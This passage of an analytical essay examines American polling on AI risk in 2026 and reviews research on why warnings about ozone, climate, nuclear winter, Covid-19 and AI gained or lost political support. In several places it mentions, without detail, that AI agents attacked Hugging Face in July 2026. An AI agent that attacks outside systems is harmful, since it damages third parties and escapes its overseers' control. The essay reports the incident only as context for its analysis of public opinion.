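Part of the gap comes from people who didn't choose a side. They made up 22% of respondents in the Politico poll and about 7% in the other. Among those who did choose, 61% (48/79) supported a pause in the Politico poll and 73% (68/93) in the other, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 12.

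The difference between adults and likely voters explains almost none of the remaining gap. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump's voters favoured a pause and 40% wanted to continue, compared with 58% and 28% of Harris's voters. The two candidates got similar numbers of votes in 2024, so about 51% of their combined voters favoured a pause and 34% wanted to continue. Among those with an opinion, 60% favoured a pause, almost the same share as among all adults.

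Most of the remaining 12 points probably come from the wording. Public First asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it, because it would bring "significant benefits". Data for Progress asked people whether they supported or opposed a proposal, which usually gets more agreement because respondents don't hear the case against it. The proposed pause was also temporary, and the ban covered a technology that doesn't exist yet. Republicans seem to have been more sensitive to the wording than Democrats. The share of Republicans who supported the bill was 63%, 19 points more than the share of Trump voters who chose a pause, while for Democrats the difference was 14 points.

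A sponsor can affect a poll by choosing the question and deciding whether to publish the answer. Data for Progress works for progressive causes, and Sanders is the best-known progressive in Congress. The 68% may still be accurate, but it measures support for an attractive description of the bill. Opponents would describe it as an open-ended halt to an industry on which much of the economy's growth depends, and a poll using that description would find less support.

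Offering a middle option changes the results even more. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four positions on what American AI companies should do, only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, also concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Some of Politico's 48% would presumably have chosen slowing down if it had been an option.

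So a politician could truthfully say that 30%, 48%, 68% or 77% of Americans want AI companies to stop or slow down. Milder measures get even more support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

### Jobs, electricity and data centres

People can dislike AI without expecting it to kill them. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The poll came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, during a debate about loss of control, so fear of misuse evidently doesn't depend on that debate.

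Job losses are a separate worry. In March, seven in ten Americans told Quinnipiac that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Far fewer feared for their own. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, a large rise of seven points in a year.

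Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on a poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also feared AI escaping human control, mentioning *Terminator* and adding that there was nothing he could do about it. In the poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which is Trump's main argument for developing AI quickly.

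Far more people oppose a local data centre than think AI is likely to cause extinction. In May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly, according to Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In *The Argument*'s poll a few weeks later, 27% thought extinction likely. Even if every one of them opposed a local data centre, about 43% of Americans would oppose one without thinking that AI will probably kill everyone. (One poll covered all adults and the other registered voters, so this is approximate.)

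People give practical reasons for opposing data centres. In an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams described in mid-September, about 60% supported limits on new ones, and many people worried about local water supplies and electricity prices. Democrats and Republicans differ more in their concern about AI's effect on the environment. About two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, up from half in 2025, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

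The general worry about energy prices may have little to do with this. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that 74% of adults considered prices a serious concern in early October, but it asked about petrol and energy together. The figure had been 43% in January, before the United States went to war with Iran, so most of the rise must come from the price of fuel. Half of the 5,062 people surveyed in October were very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

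Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that extinction fears and opposition to data centres are distinct kinds of opposition to the same thing. That is mostly right, although the two overlap. In the November exit polls, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

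Campaigners for AI safety have a reason to combine these worries. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from a group that commissions polls on AI policy, lists lost jobs and the demands of data centres among the arguments that strengthen the case for regulation. A coalition like this may be large enough to pass regulation that might not reduce the risk of extinction. For example, when one county refuses a data centre, the developer builds it in the next county, and the models trained there are just as dangerous.

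### How much AI matters when people vote

Salience, or how much an issue matters to people, is harder to measure than belief because the result depends on how much the pollster prompts them. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series is the strictest test because it lets people name the country's main problem in their own words. *The Argument* asked voters for their two top issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gave registered voters 16 issues and asked how important each was to their vote. In November, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported what voters said about AI data centres in exit polls.

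| Measure of salience | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Named technology as the most important problem (Gallup, September) | 1% |
| Put AI among their top two issues (*The Argument*, May–June) | 6% |
| Called AI very important to their vote (Pew, October) | 44% |
| Called AI data centres a major factor in their vote (CBS, November) | Over half |

All four figures may be accurate, but the larger ones mean less than they seem to, because people can call any number of issues very important. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in the Pew poll, in which 84% called the economy very important. In the exit polls, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, according to CBS News (2026), so a little over half for data centres is not very high by comparison.

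The Gallup figure is an imperfect measure of concern about AI because Gallup has no separate category for it. The 1% includes people with other complaints about computers, while someone who fears losing her job to AI might have said "jobs". Gallup also started its September interviews around the beginning of the month, so many may have taken place before the loudest warnings. But technology had not gone above 1% in any month since March, despite Mythos in April and the attack on Hugging Face in July. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 13% named the cost of living.

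In *The Argument*'s poll, believing that AI would probably end humanity hardly affected whether voters ranked it among their top two issues. A quarter of voters held this belief but did not rank AI that highly, and they made up over 90% of those who thought extinction likely. Only about 2% of all voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, so roughly two thirds of the 6% who ranked it there did so for some other reason.

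Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter can care about an issue and still rank two others above it, particularly if prices are rising and extinction seems far away. She may also say that extinction is likely without really believing it, since her answer has no consequences for her. People who truly expected to die from AI would probably behave differently in other ways too.

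An issue also can't decide many votes unless voters see a difference between the candidates on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few people thought either party was better at dealing with it. Voters who feared AI therefore had little reason to choose a party because of it.

The exit polls fit this explanation. When voters chose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, most gave one of those two answers (Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026)).

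Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democratic candidates, and CBS argued from this that the opposition helped the Democrats. This is weak evidence because Democrats won the national election, so most people who held almost any popular opinion probably voted for them. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre and still voted Republican. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both made data centres central to their campaigns and won, but many Democrats who campaigned on other issues also won.

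Data centres may matter more in choosing between candidates of the same party. In the Pew poll, 61% of voters disliked politicians who supported building data centres nearby, and 8% liked such politicians. Even among Republican voters, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them. A Republican who would never vote for a Democrat could still choose the primary candidate who opposed the local data centre.

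AI is about as salient to voters as climate change. Climate change also got 1% in Gallup's September poll, and 41% in the Pew poll called it very important. But the parties are much further apart on climate. In the Pew poll, 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters called the environment and climate policy very important, compared with 54% and 34% for AI.

### Did the September warnings change opinion?

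Different wording can move a poll result by 20 points, so only a repeated question can reliably show a change. Quinnipiac asked people three times whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% said more harm in March 2026, up from 44% in April 2025. At the end of September, after Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and three weeks of news about extinction, 53% said more harm.

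The question is about daily life, so someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. But the answers at least show that the warnings didn't make people more hostile to AI in general, and that the big change came earlier.

Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face came too late to explain that earlier change. AI 2027 came out at the right time, in April 2025, but it reached too few people directly to explain the change. Eleven percent of American adults is roughly 29 million people, while the scenario's website had almost a million visitors in its first weeks. Even if every visitor had been an American adult who turned against AI because of it, they would account for less than half a percentage point. The scenario could have had a larger indirect effect through the news, though it would have competed with stories about jobs, schools and chatbots.

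Other pollsters also found that attitudes had worsened before September. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans had become more negative about AI after two years of improving attitudes, with the biggest shift among young adults. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%. The two aren't strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Excluding the unsure respondents raises Pew's figure to 75%, which would suggest a fall by October. If they would otherwise have said the pace was about right, it stays at 63%. Neither calculation suggests that the warnings caused a rise.

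Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that this was a classic technology panic, with few harms today and much fear about the future. In every country surveyed except Spain, at least a third of people had rarely or never used AI, and he expected their fear to fade as they used it more. He may be right in the long run, but so far American opinion has gone the other way. Quinnipiac found in March that people were using AI more and liking it less. Adults under 30, who grew up with the technology, are more concerned about its speed than those over 60.

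Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart even though the overall figure hardly changed. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. Between the two polls, Trump called the danger a hoax, and a statement like that from a party's leader could make his supporters less worried. In Politico's poll, his voters were also more likely than Harris's to say that the insiders' warnings were a marketing ploy.

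But the two polls came from different organisations and asked different questions, which may explain part of the gap. YouGov got 71% for all Americans with a similar question three weeks earlier, and its later total must have been lower because no party group was above 71%. Still, a Republican fall of about 16 points is more than wording normally produces between such similar questions. It is the best sign so far that AI could come to divide voters by party, as climate change has, though a single comparison can't establish this.

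A third round of an existing survey, conducted after September, could show whether Republicans really changed their minds. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, and breaks the answers down by party. With samples of that size, a change of about four points among all adults, or six or seven among Republicans, would be larger than chance alone normally produces.

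In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry during the same weeks of warnings. British politicians had not called the danger a hoax, so the reported rise is compatible with Trump having affected American opinion, but also with a longer trend that began before September.

### Experiments with AI warnings

Researchers can test whether a warning changes voters' minds by randomly deciding who receives it. Polls taken before and after an event can't show what caused a change in opinion, because many things happen at once.

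Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published the largest such test in 2025. In three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, although critics of existential warnings often say that talk of extinction distracts from such harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

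The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, that worrying about extinction leaves readers less worried about other risks. They don't test the version that matters most for policy, that work on extinction risk takes limited legislative time and foundation money away from other risks, because respondents could say they were very concerned about every risk without having to choose among them. Participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments don't show how long the extra concern lasts or whether it would persist if a president called the danger a hoax.

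*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, tested forecasts more directly. In March 2024, they surveyed 2,440 American adults, who were randomly assigned to read that experts expected AI to be able to replace human workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. Reading a forecast made people slightly more anxious about automation, but it did not much change when they expected job losses or how much they supported policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

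This result casts doubt on the idea that a more alarming date will produce more political action. The dates given to the groups differed by up to 34 years, far more than the two or three years that critics and defenders of AI 2027 argued about. The forecast was also about job losses, which are easier to imagine than superintelligence. But a short text from unnamed experts is a weak treatment, and in early 2024 many people may not have believed that AI could do their job two years later. People who read the same forecast after watching AI do part of their work might respond differently.

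The most dramatic figure comes from an event at Harvard, where the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the public. After an evening on the subject, people may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

An audience's median estimate can rise without anyone changing their mind, if the least worried people leave before the second vote. Suppose estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the median is 50%. If the least worried 40% of the audience leave, the remaining estimates run from 40% to 100%, with a median of 70%. Organisers can rule this out by matching each person's two answers, but they would still need a comparison group to know what caused any change, and a later survey to know whether it lasted.

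### The model and its messenger

None of these studies separates the effect of a model from that of the person presenting it. Menon and Zhang come closest, because they varied the date in the forecast while always attributing it to experts. Their result suggests the date itself has little influence. But they didn't vary who made the forecast, or whether it came from a calculation or someone's judgement, so their study can't show whether a model makes a warning more convincing.

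A better experiment would use four versions of the same warning. In two, the speaker would be a researcher who had resigned from an AI company, and in the other two, an academic with no connection to the industry. One version from each speaker would include a trend line and a calculated date, and the other would give only the speaker's opinion. Comparing everyone who saw the calculation with everyone who didn't would require about 1,600 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in support for a policy. Testing whether the calculation makes more difference for one speaker than the other would require several times as many people.

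The polls give some reason to think that voters' response to a warning depends on who gives it. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in all six countries that Public First surveyed, people tended to think AI company staff who warned of extinction sincerely believed it. These findings are compatible if people trust insiders more when they speak against their own interests. Coxon gave up shares and offered no calculation, whereas Amodei runs a company that was about to sell shares.

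## Why do some warnings keep political support while others lose it?

In the 1980s, ozone chemists made worse predictions than climate modellers, but in the United States only the ozone warning kept the support of both parties. Political scientists usually explain such differences by institutional factors, such as how long the public pays attention and whether a proposal is ready when it does. Psychologists study why individuals accept or reject a claim, and sociologists of science study who trusts a model.

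The two explanations with the best experimental support are that people doubt a problem more when they dislike its remedy and that they follow politicians they already trust. False alarms and admissions of uncertainty do less harm than forecasters tend to fear. But most of the experiments measure what people say minutes after reading a short text, whereas a treaty needs support for years.

### Attention and policy windows

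Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in a problem rises and falls in a cycle that has little to do with how serious the problem is. At first only specialists know about the problem. Then some event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving it quickly. They later discover that a solution would be expensive, or would take something away from people who benefit from the problem, often including themselves. Interest then declines to a low level, though usually one higher than before the alarm.

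Downs thought an issue was most likely to fade if most people did not suffer from it, if its causes also brought large benefits, and if it stopped being exciting. No AI catastrophe has harmed voters so far, and the industry that might cause one produces much of America's economic growth. On this theory, the alarm of September 2026 should fade as people learn what a slowdown would cost, unless new incidents revive it.

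Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, blamed the press for a similar cycle. In her account, reporters exaggerate a danger until everyone is frightened, then look for doubters and declare the movement dead. That kind of backlash would happen regardless of how much the remedy costs.

Attention to the ozone layer faded after the 1978 ban on CFC sprays and returned with the ozone hole, much as Downs would expect. The Montreal Protocol survived the next decline in interest because, as Downs also noted, laws and agencies created when attention peaks tend to last after it fades. When a congressman tried to repeal the phase-out in 1995, it hardly mattered whether voters were still thinking about ozone. Such measures can still be repealed, as the EPA's 2009 finding on greenhouse gases was.

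The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments suddenly adopt ideas they have ignored for years, using 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three things must coincide for this to happen: a problem that officials recognise, a proposal that someone has already worked out, and a favourable political mood. A crisis or an election can open a "policy window", a brief period when all three coincide.

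Kingdon's theory predicts that a warning will achieve little if nobody has a proposal ready. The ozone negotiators had signed the Vienna Convention two months before the British team reported the hole, so they already had a treaty to which they could add binding limits. A weakness of the theory is that people usually identify a window of opportunity afterwards, from the fact that a law passed. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face should count as a window by most definitions, and the main federal safety rules were already in draft, but Congress had not passed them by early December.

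### Relevance, credibility and fairness

In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, Cash, Clark and colleagues found that scientific advice is more likely to influence environmental policy if its users consider it relevant, credible and legitimate. Advice is legitimate if people think the process that produced it treated their interests fairly. The paper calls relevance "salience", meaning usefulness to a decision-maker, not importance to voters. The three qualities can conflict. A scientist who works closely with ministers will probably give more relevant advice, but may look less independent.

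European negotiators got this kind of advice from a model of acid rain. Sulphur from power stations crosses borders and falls as acid on other countries' lakes and forests. In 1985, 21 governments agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by at least 30% each. They took this first step without any model that combined emissions, weather and damage, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*.

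The RAINS model made it practical to set a different target for each country. Researchers developed it in the 1980s at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which had members from both sides of the Cold War. *Acid Rain*, a history of the project, describes the model's three linked parts, which estimated how much pollution each country would produce, where the air would carry it and what damage it would do. An official could choose an energy policy and a level of pollution control and see the projected consequences.

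For each place, the model adds up the acid from every country:

acid landing there = sum of (each country's emissions × share that lands there).

The computer then looks for the cheapest set of national cuts that keeps the total below a limit. In an invented example, countries A and B each emit 1,000 tonnes of sulphur a year, and 40% of A's and 10% of B's lands on the same forest. The forest receives 500 tonnes a year, and negotiators want to reduce this to 300. If both countries must cut by the same percentage, each has to cut 40%, and at €500 a tonne they pay €400,000 in total. If only A cuts its emissions, by 50%, the forest also receives 300 tonnes, and the cut costs €250,000.

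A pays the whole bill under the cheaper plan, so it has to believe that the figures are right and that nobody has rigged the model against it. RAINS was partly protected from that suspicion. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* describes collaboration between Eastern and Western scientists, and says such models are meant to consider fairness as well as cost. The 1994 sulphur treaty made this search for the cheapest cuts its guiding principle, according to IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*. Governments still bargained over the results, and Britain got until 2010 to complete an 80% cut.

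IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes RAINS as the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement, and says governments could not have negotiated a later treaty on several pollutants without such a model. The institute is judging its own work, but the claim is plausible for a treaty that complicated. However, RAINS had an easier task than most warnings, because governments had already accepted that acid rain was a problem and used the model to divide up the emissions cuts. Its users were officials, so its influence didn't depend on voters believing it.

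Cash and colleagues' three qualities (relevance, credibility and fairness) fit several of the failures. World3 contained no separate countries, and scientists in Argentina thought its remedy would keep poor countries poor. Chinese officials' main objection to Dario Amodei's plan for AI, its chip controls, was also about fairness. Governments may have made little use of the International AI Safety Report because it recommends no policies, which makes it less relevant to their decisions. But the audience judges all three qualities, so after a warning succeeds, it is easy to assume that the audience found it credible.

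### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested whether people doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. They ran four studies, and the experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each (Duke Today, 2014). In one, Americans considered scientists' estimate of future warming together with a possible remedy. According to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans accepted the estimate when the remedy was taxes or regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology from the free market.

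The scientific estimate was the same in both cases, so the remedy must have changed the answers. The size of the effect is much less certain. If the 120 people divide evenly by party and by remedy, each remedy group would include only 30 Republicans. The 33-point difference would then have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 10 to 56 points.

Campbell and Kay found the same tendency among liberals. Supporters of gun control became more sceptical about a crime problem when the proposed remedy conflicted with their views on guns. *The nature and origins of political polarization over science* contrasts two explanations of why conservatives reject some scientific findings. One is that conservatives have a distinctive psychology. The other, which the result about guns supports, is that the context determines which side finds a claim threatening.

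Solution aversion predicts that a warning will lose support when people start to associate it with a remedy they dislike, even if no new evidence appears. This fits the case of nuclear winter, which Carl Sagan tied to deep cuts in warheads. On AI, a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered American voters found broad agreement that regulation is needed, but six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone (Fox News, 2026). By the same logic, a warning whose only remedy is a treaty would start at a disadvantage among Republicans.

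Politicians may react in the same way. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The parties cooperated while the proposals were flexible and legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Agreement weakened as lobbying became more coordinated and the proposals stronger. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, so the survey may overrepresent those already interested in AI.

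Changing the remedy seems to work better than changing the language. In a 2026 replication by Voit and colleagues, listed in FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, presenting environmental appeals in terms of conservative values did not narrow the divide between liberals and conservatives.

### Following trusted politicians

In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (2022), Flores, Cole and colleagues tested how the source of a plan affected support for it among 12,955 people in seven countries in August 2020. Each person read about either an 18-month lockdown to keep cases down or a six-month lockdown that gave more weight to the economy. The researchers varied whether the plan came from liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both or nonpartisan experts.

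People liked a plan more when their own side proposed it. Plans from coalitions and experts had wider support. The United States was not unusually divided. A follow-up with 2,463 Americans, about sharing vaccines with other countries, gave similar results. The effect was reliable but modest, with warmth towards a plan's proposer accounting for about 4% of the variation in support that the other factors left unexplained.

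A voter might reasonably use a party's name as a clue to what a policy contains. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) used Donald Trump's name instead, which was a less reliable clue because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions. They told some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him in either direction.

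If AI works the same way, Trump could raise Republican support for safety rules about as easily as he could lower it. But *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* built on the same design and found that when people cared about an issue, they were less likely to follow Trump against the usual party line and more likely to follow him when he agreed with it. Few voters rank AI among their main concerns, so most of them should be easy to sway.

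Elite cues also explain why the same danger divides one country and not another. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* describes how Canadian politicians and the public responded to Covid-19 without splitting by party. In the United States, leaders disagreed well before most Americans saw the virus as a serious threat, according to *Examining the Left‐Right Divide Through the Lens of a Global Crisis*. Voters could therefore follow their party's position before they had any experience of the disease.

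Not every study finds that the messenger matters. *The Effects of Source Cues and Issue Frames During COVID-19* found no sign that a source's expertise changed people's answers about the pandemic, perhaps because opinions had already hardened. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) mapped which survey answers depended on which others. Whether people thought existing rules went far enough was among the best predictors of whether they wanted new ones, and ideology was linked to support for new rules mostly through that judgement. But a survey taken at a single point in time can't rule out that people took that judgement from a politician.

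American voters do not yet have settled party positions on AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said she would have done about the same on AI regulation. The parties agreed far less on other issues. But The Washington Times (2026) reported that opinions of AI companies have already split by party. Republicans and Democrats viewed the companies about equally well in 2024, but by May 2026 Republicans had become more positive and hardly any Democrats had a favourable view.

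*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, compared possible messengers by showing voters real quotations about AI. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV, who asked developers to cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against ordinary workers. Voters agreed least with the investor Marc Andreessen. Each man had said something different, so the survey can't show whether voters were judging the speaker or the statement.

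### False alarms

Forecasters often worry that people will stop listening to warnings after a few false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found evidence of this in American tornado records from 1986 to 2004. More people died in areas where the weather service had recently issued more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29%.

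A 2015 laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found a weaker effect. Participants used a temperature forecast and a recommendation to decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads. They trusted the recommendations less when false alarms were more common, but a slightly lower false-alarm rate did not noticeably improve their decisions. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice.

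Even an ideal forecaster causes many false alarms when the possible harm is great enough. If a disaster would cost fifty times as much as preventing it, a government should be willing to act at a 2% chance, although in 49 out of 50 such cases the disaster would not have happened even without action. Critics will correctly point out in those cases that nothing would have gone wrong, but this doesn't mean the government should have done nothing.

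Weather forecasts are a poor guide to how people receive warnings about extinction, because people hear hundreds of forecasts and learn the result within hours. A warning about a unique event has no record of its own, so critics judge it by the record of other warnings. The physicist Russell Seitz grouped nuclear winter with the "Population Bomb", and Trump dismissed AI warnings by citing a climate target he had mistaken for a failed prediction. A forecaster can therefore lose trust because of someone else's warning, even if that warning hasn't failed.

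### Stating uncertainty

In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 participants in total, on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. One took place on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of their uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figures and their source only slightly less. Most of the loss came from vague wording, such as saying that a figure might be somewhat higher or lower, while giving a numerical range had little effect on trust.

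Acknowledging uncertainty about the future may even help. In a 2019 study, Lauren Howe and colleagues showed a national sample of Americans a prediction about rising seas. Adding a best and a worst case made people trust the scientists more, but adding only a worst case did not. The gain disappeared when people also read that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

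On this evidence, the AI 2027 team would have lost little by printing a range of dates beside the year in its title. The finding about storm surges is less encouraging for warnings of catastrophe, because honest forecasters have to admit that parts of the danger can't be quantified. The experiments also didn't include opponents, who can use even a candid range to argue for delay. Exxon's 1988 memo, for example, proposed emphasising uncertainty.

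### Who trusts a model most?

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern in how much people trusted the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Engineers who built the guidance systems had doubts because they knew the weak points. Outsiders, such as opponents of the missiles and people who preferred bombers, also had doubts. The most confident people relied on the missiles but had not built them. MacKenzie called this the certainty trough, because uncertainty dips in the middle when graphed against distance from the engineering work. The graph was a rough sketch, not based on measurements.

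MacKenzie's observation suggests that support from a model's users will be fragile, because they may learn of the builders' doubts only when something goes wrong. *AI 2027* is a good example, since Eli Lifland's forecast was later than the date in its title, and a White House adviser reportedly felt misled when Daniel Kokotajlo revised his date. METR's researchers have likewise written more about the limits of their time-horizon chart than most people who share it do.

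People who build a model sometimes trust its results more than other scientists do. Sagan helped produce the first nuclear winter results and was more confident in public than many of his peers. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers in the 1990s, found that some spoke of their simulations almost as if they were the real atmosphere. Colleagues who worked with observations were sometimes more critical.

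Better modelling practice could reduce the gap between what builders know and what users believe. In June 2020, with Covid-19 models in mind, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues published a manifesto in *Nature* on how models should serve society. They asked modellers to:

- test how the results change when all the uncertain assumptions vary together
- avoid adding more detail than the data can support
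- explain whose purposes and interests shaped the model
- refuse to give precise numbers that the evidence doesn't justify
- admit what nobody knows.

Varying assumptions one at a time can hide most of the uncertainty, because small errors in several assumptions can multiply. Varying them together would have exposed problems in *AI 2027*, whose model treated its 10% acceleration as certain, and in Imperial's Report 9, which said little about how errors in its inputs could grow.

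These are good rules for building models, but they probably do little to keep a warning popular. Saltelli and colleagues want modellers to admit what they don't know, but in Howe's experiment that kind of admission cancelled the gain in trust. Sensitivity analysis also doesn't make a lockdown cheaper or win a party leader's support for one.

### Comparing the six warnings

The table shows how six warnings compare on the factors that these theories consider important.

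| Warning | Accuracy | Cost of the remedy | Substitutes | Visible event | Messenger | Party division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Unstable; missed the hole | Low | Yes, once a ban made them profitable | Ozone hole | Academic chemists, later DuPont | Little |
| Climate | Good | High | Few in 1988, many now | Gradual damage | Government and university scientists | Wide in the US |
| Growth | Mixed; main test still to come | Very high | None for growth itself | Oil crisis, from another cause | MIT team and a club with many industrialists | Little |
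| Nuclear winter | Untested; early estimates lowered | Very high | None that governments accepted | None | Sagan, a critic of the arms race | Mainly hawks against doves |
| Covid-19 | Fatality rate right; spread underestimated | Very high but temporary | Vaccines, from December 2020 | Full hospitals | Government advisers | Wide in the US, smaller in Britain |
| AI | Progress underestimated; catastrophe untested | Low for disclosure, high for a pause | None agreed | Attack on Hugging Face | Researchers and company heads | Small, perhaps growing |

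Accuracy does not predict political support in these cases. The ozone warning led to a lasting treaty despite unstable estimates, while Republican belief in climate change fell even though climate projections proved accurate. Timing alone makes a simple link unlikely, because senators in 1988 could judge only whether James Hansen's projection seemed credible, not how well it would match temperatures decades later.

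The size of an estimate can affect political support even when nobody knows whether the estimate is accurate. American support for ozone rules weakened in the early 1980s as forecasts of ozone loss shrank, although no one had yet shown that the smaller forecasts were more accurate. Accuracy can matter later, when a visible failure gives opponents an example, as the failed forecast about the Kuwait oil fires did for critics of nuclear winter.

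The cost of the remedy matches the outcomes better. The ozone warning had the cheapest remedy and kept its support. Governments have passed laws that make AI companies publish safety plans, but none that makes them slow down, which would cost more. Covid-19 is an exception. Lockdowns cost more than any other remedy in the table, but governments imposed them within days, and 85% of British people still supported the third lockdown. People could see the hospitals filling and feared for themselves, which seems to have outweighed the cost for a time.

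Visible events have less effect on their own. The oil crisis first helped *The Limits to Growth* and then hurt it, and the attack on Hugging Face had produced no federal law by early December 2026. The entries for messengers are harder to compare because a warning can have several. DuPont's support probably mattered so much because the company had opposed the same rules for years. Party division differs from the other factors because losing one party's support is part of the outcome they are meant to explain.

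Six cases are far too few to choose between six explanations. If every column held random yes-or-no values, there would still be a 77% chance that at least one column matched the outcomes, or their exact opposite, in five or more of the six cases.

The six warnings are also a biased sample, because they all became famous, unlike warnings that officials dealt with quietly, as they did with much of acid rain, or that nobody noticed. The cases also influenced one another, since negotiators modelled Kyoto on Montreal and Trump used climate warnings to dismiss AI ones. Whether a warning looks successful depends on when it is judged. *The Limits to Growth* would have looked like a success in 1973, and the ozone warning would have looked like a disappointment in 1981, after the EPA's plan to freeze CFC production had failed.

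A fairer test would start from a complete list, such as every warning that a national science academy published over several decades. Researchers who did not know what happened next would rate each warning for cost, substitutes and the other factors, and someone else would record whether support lasted.
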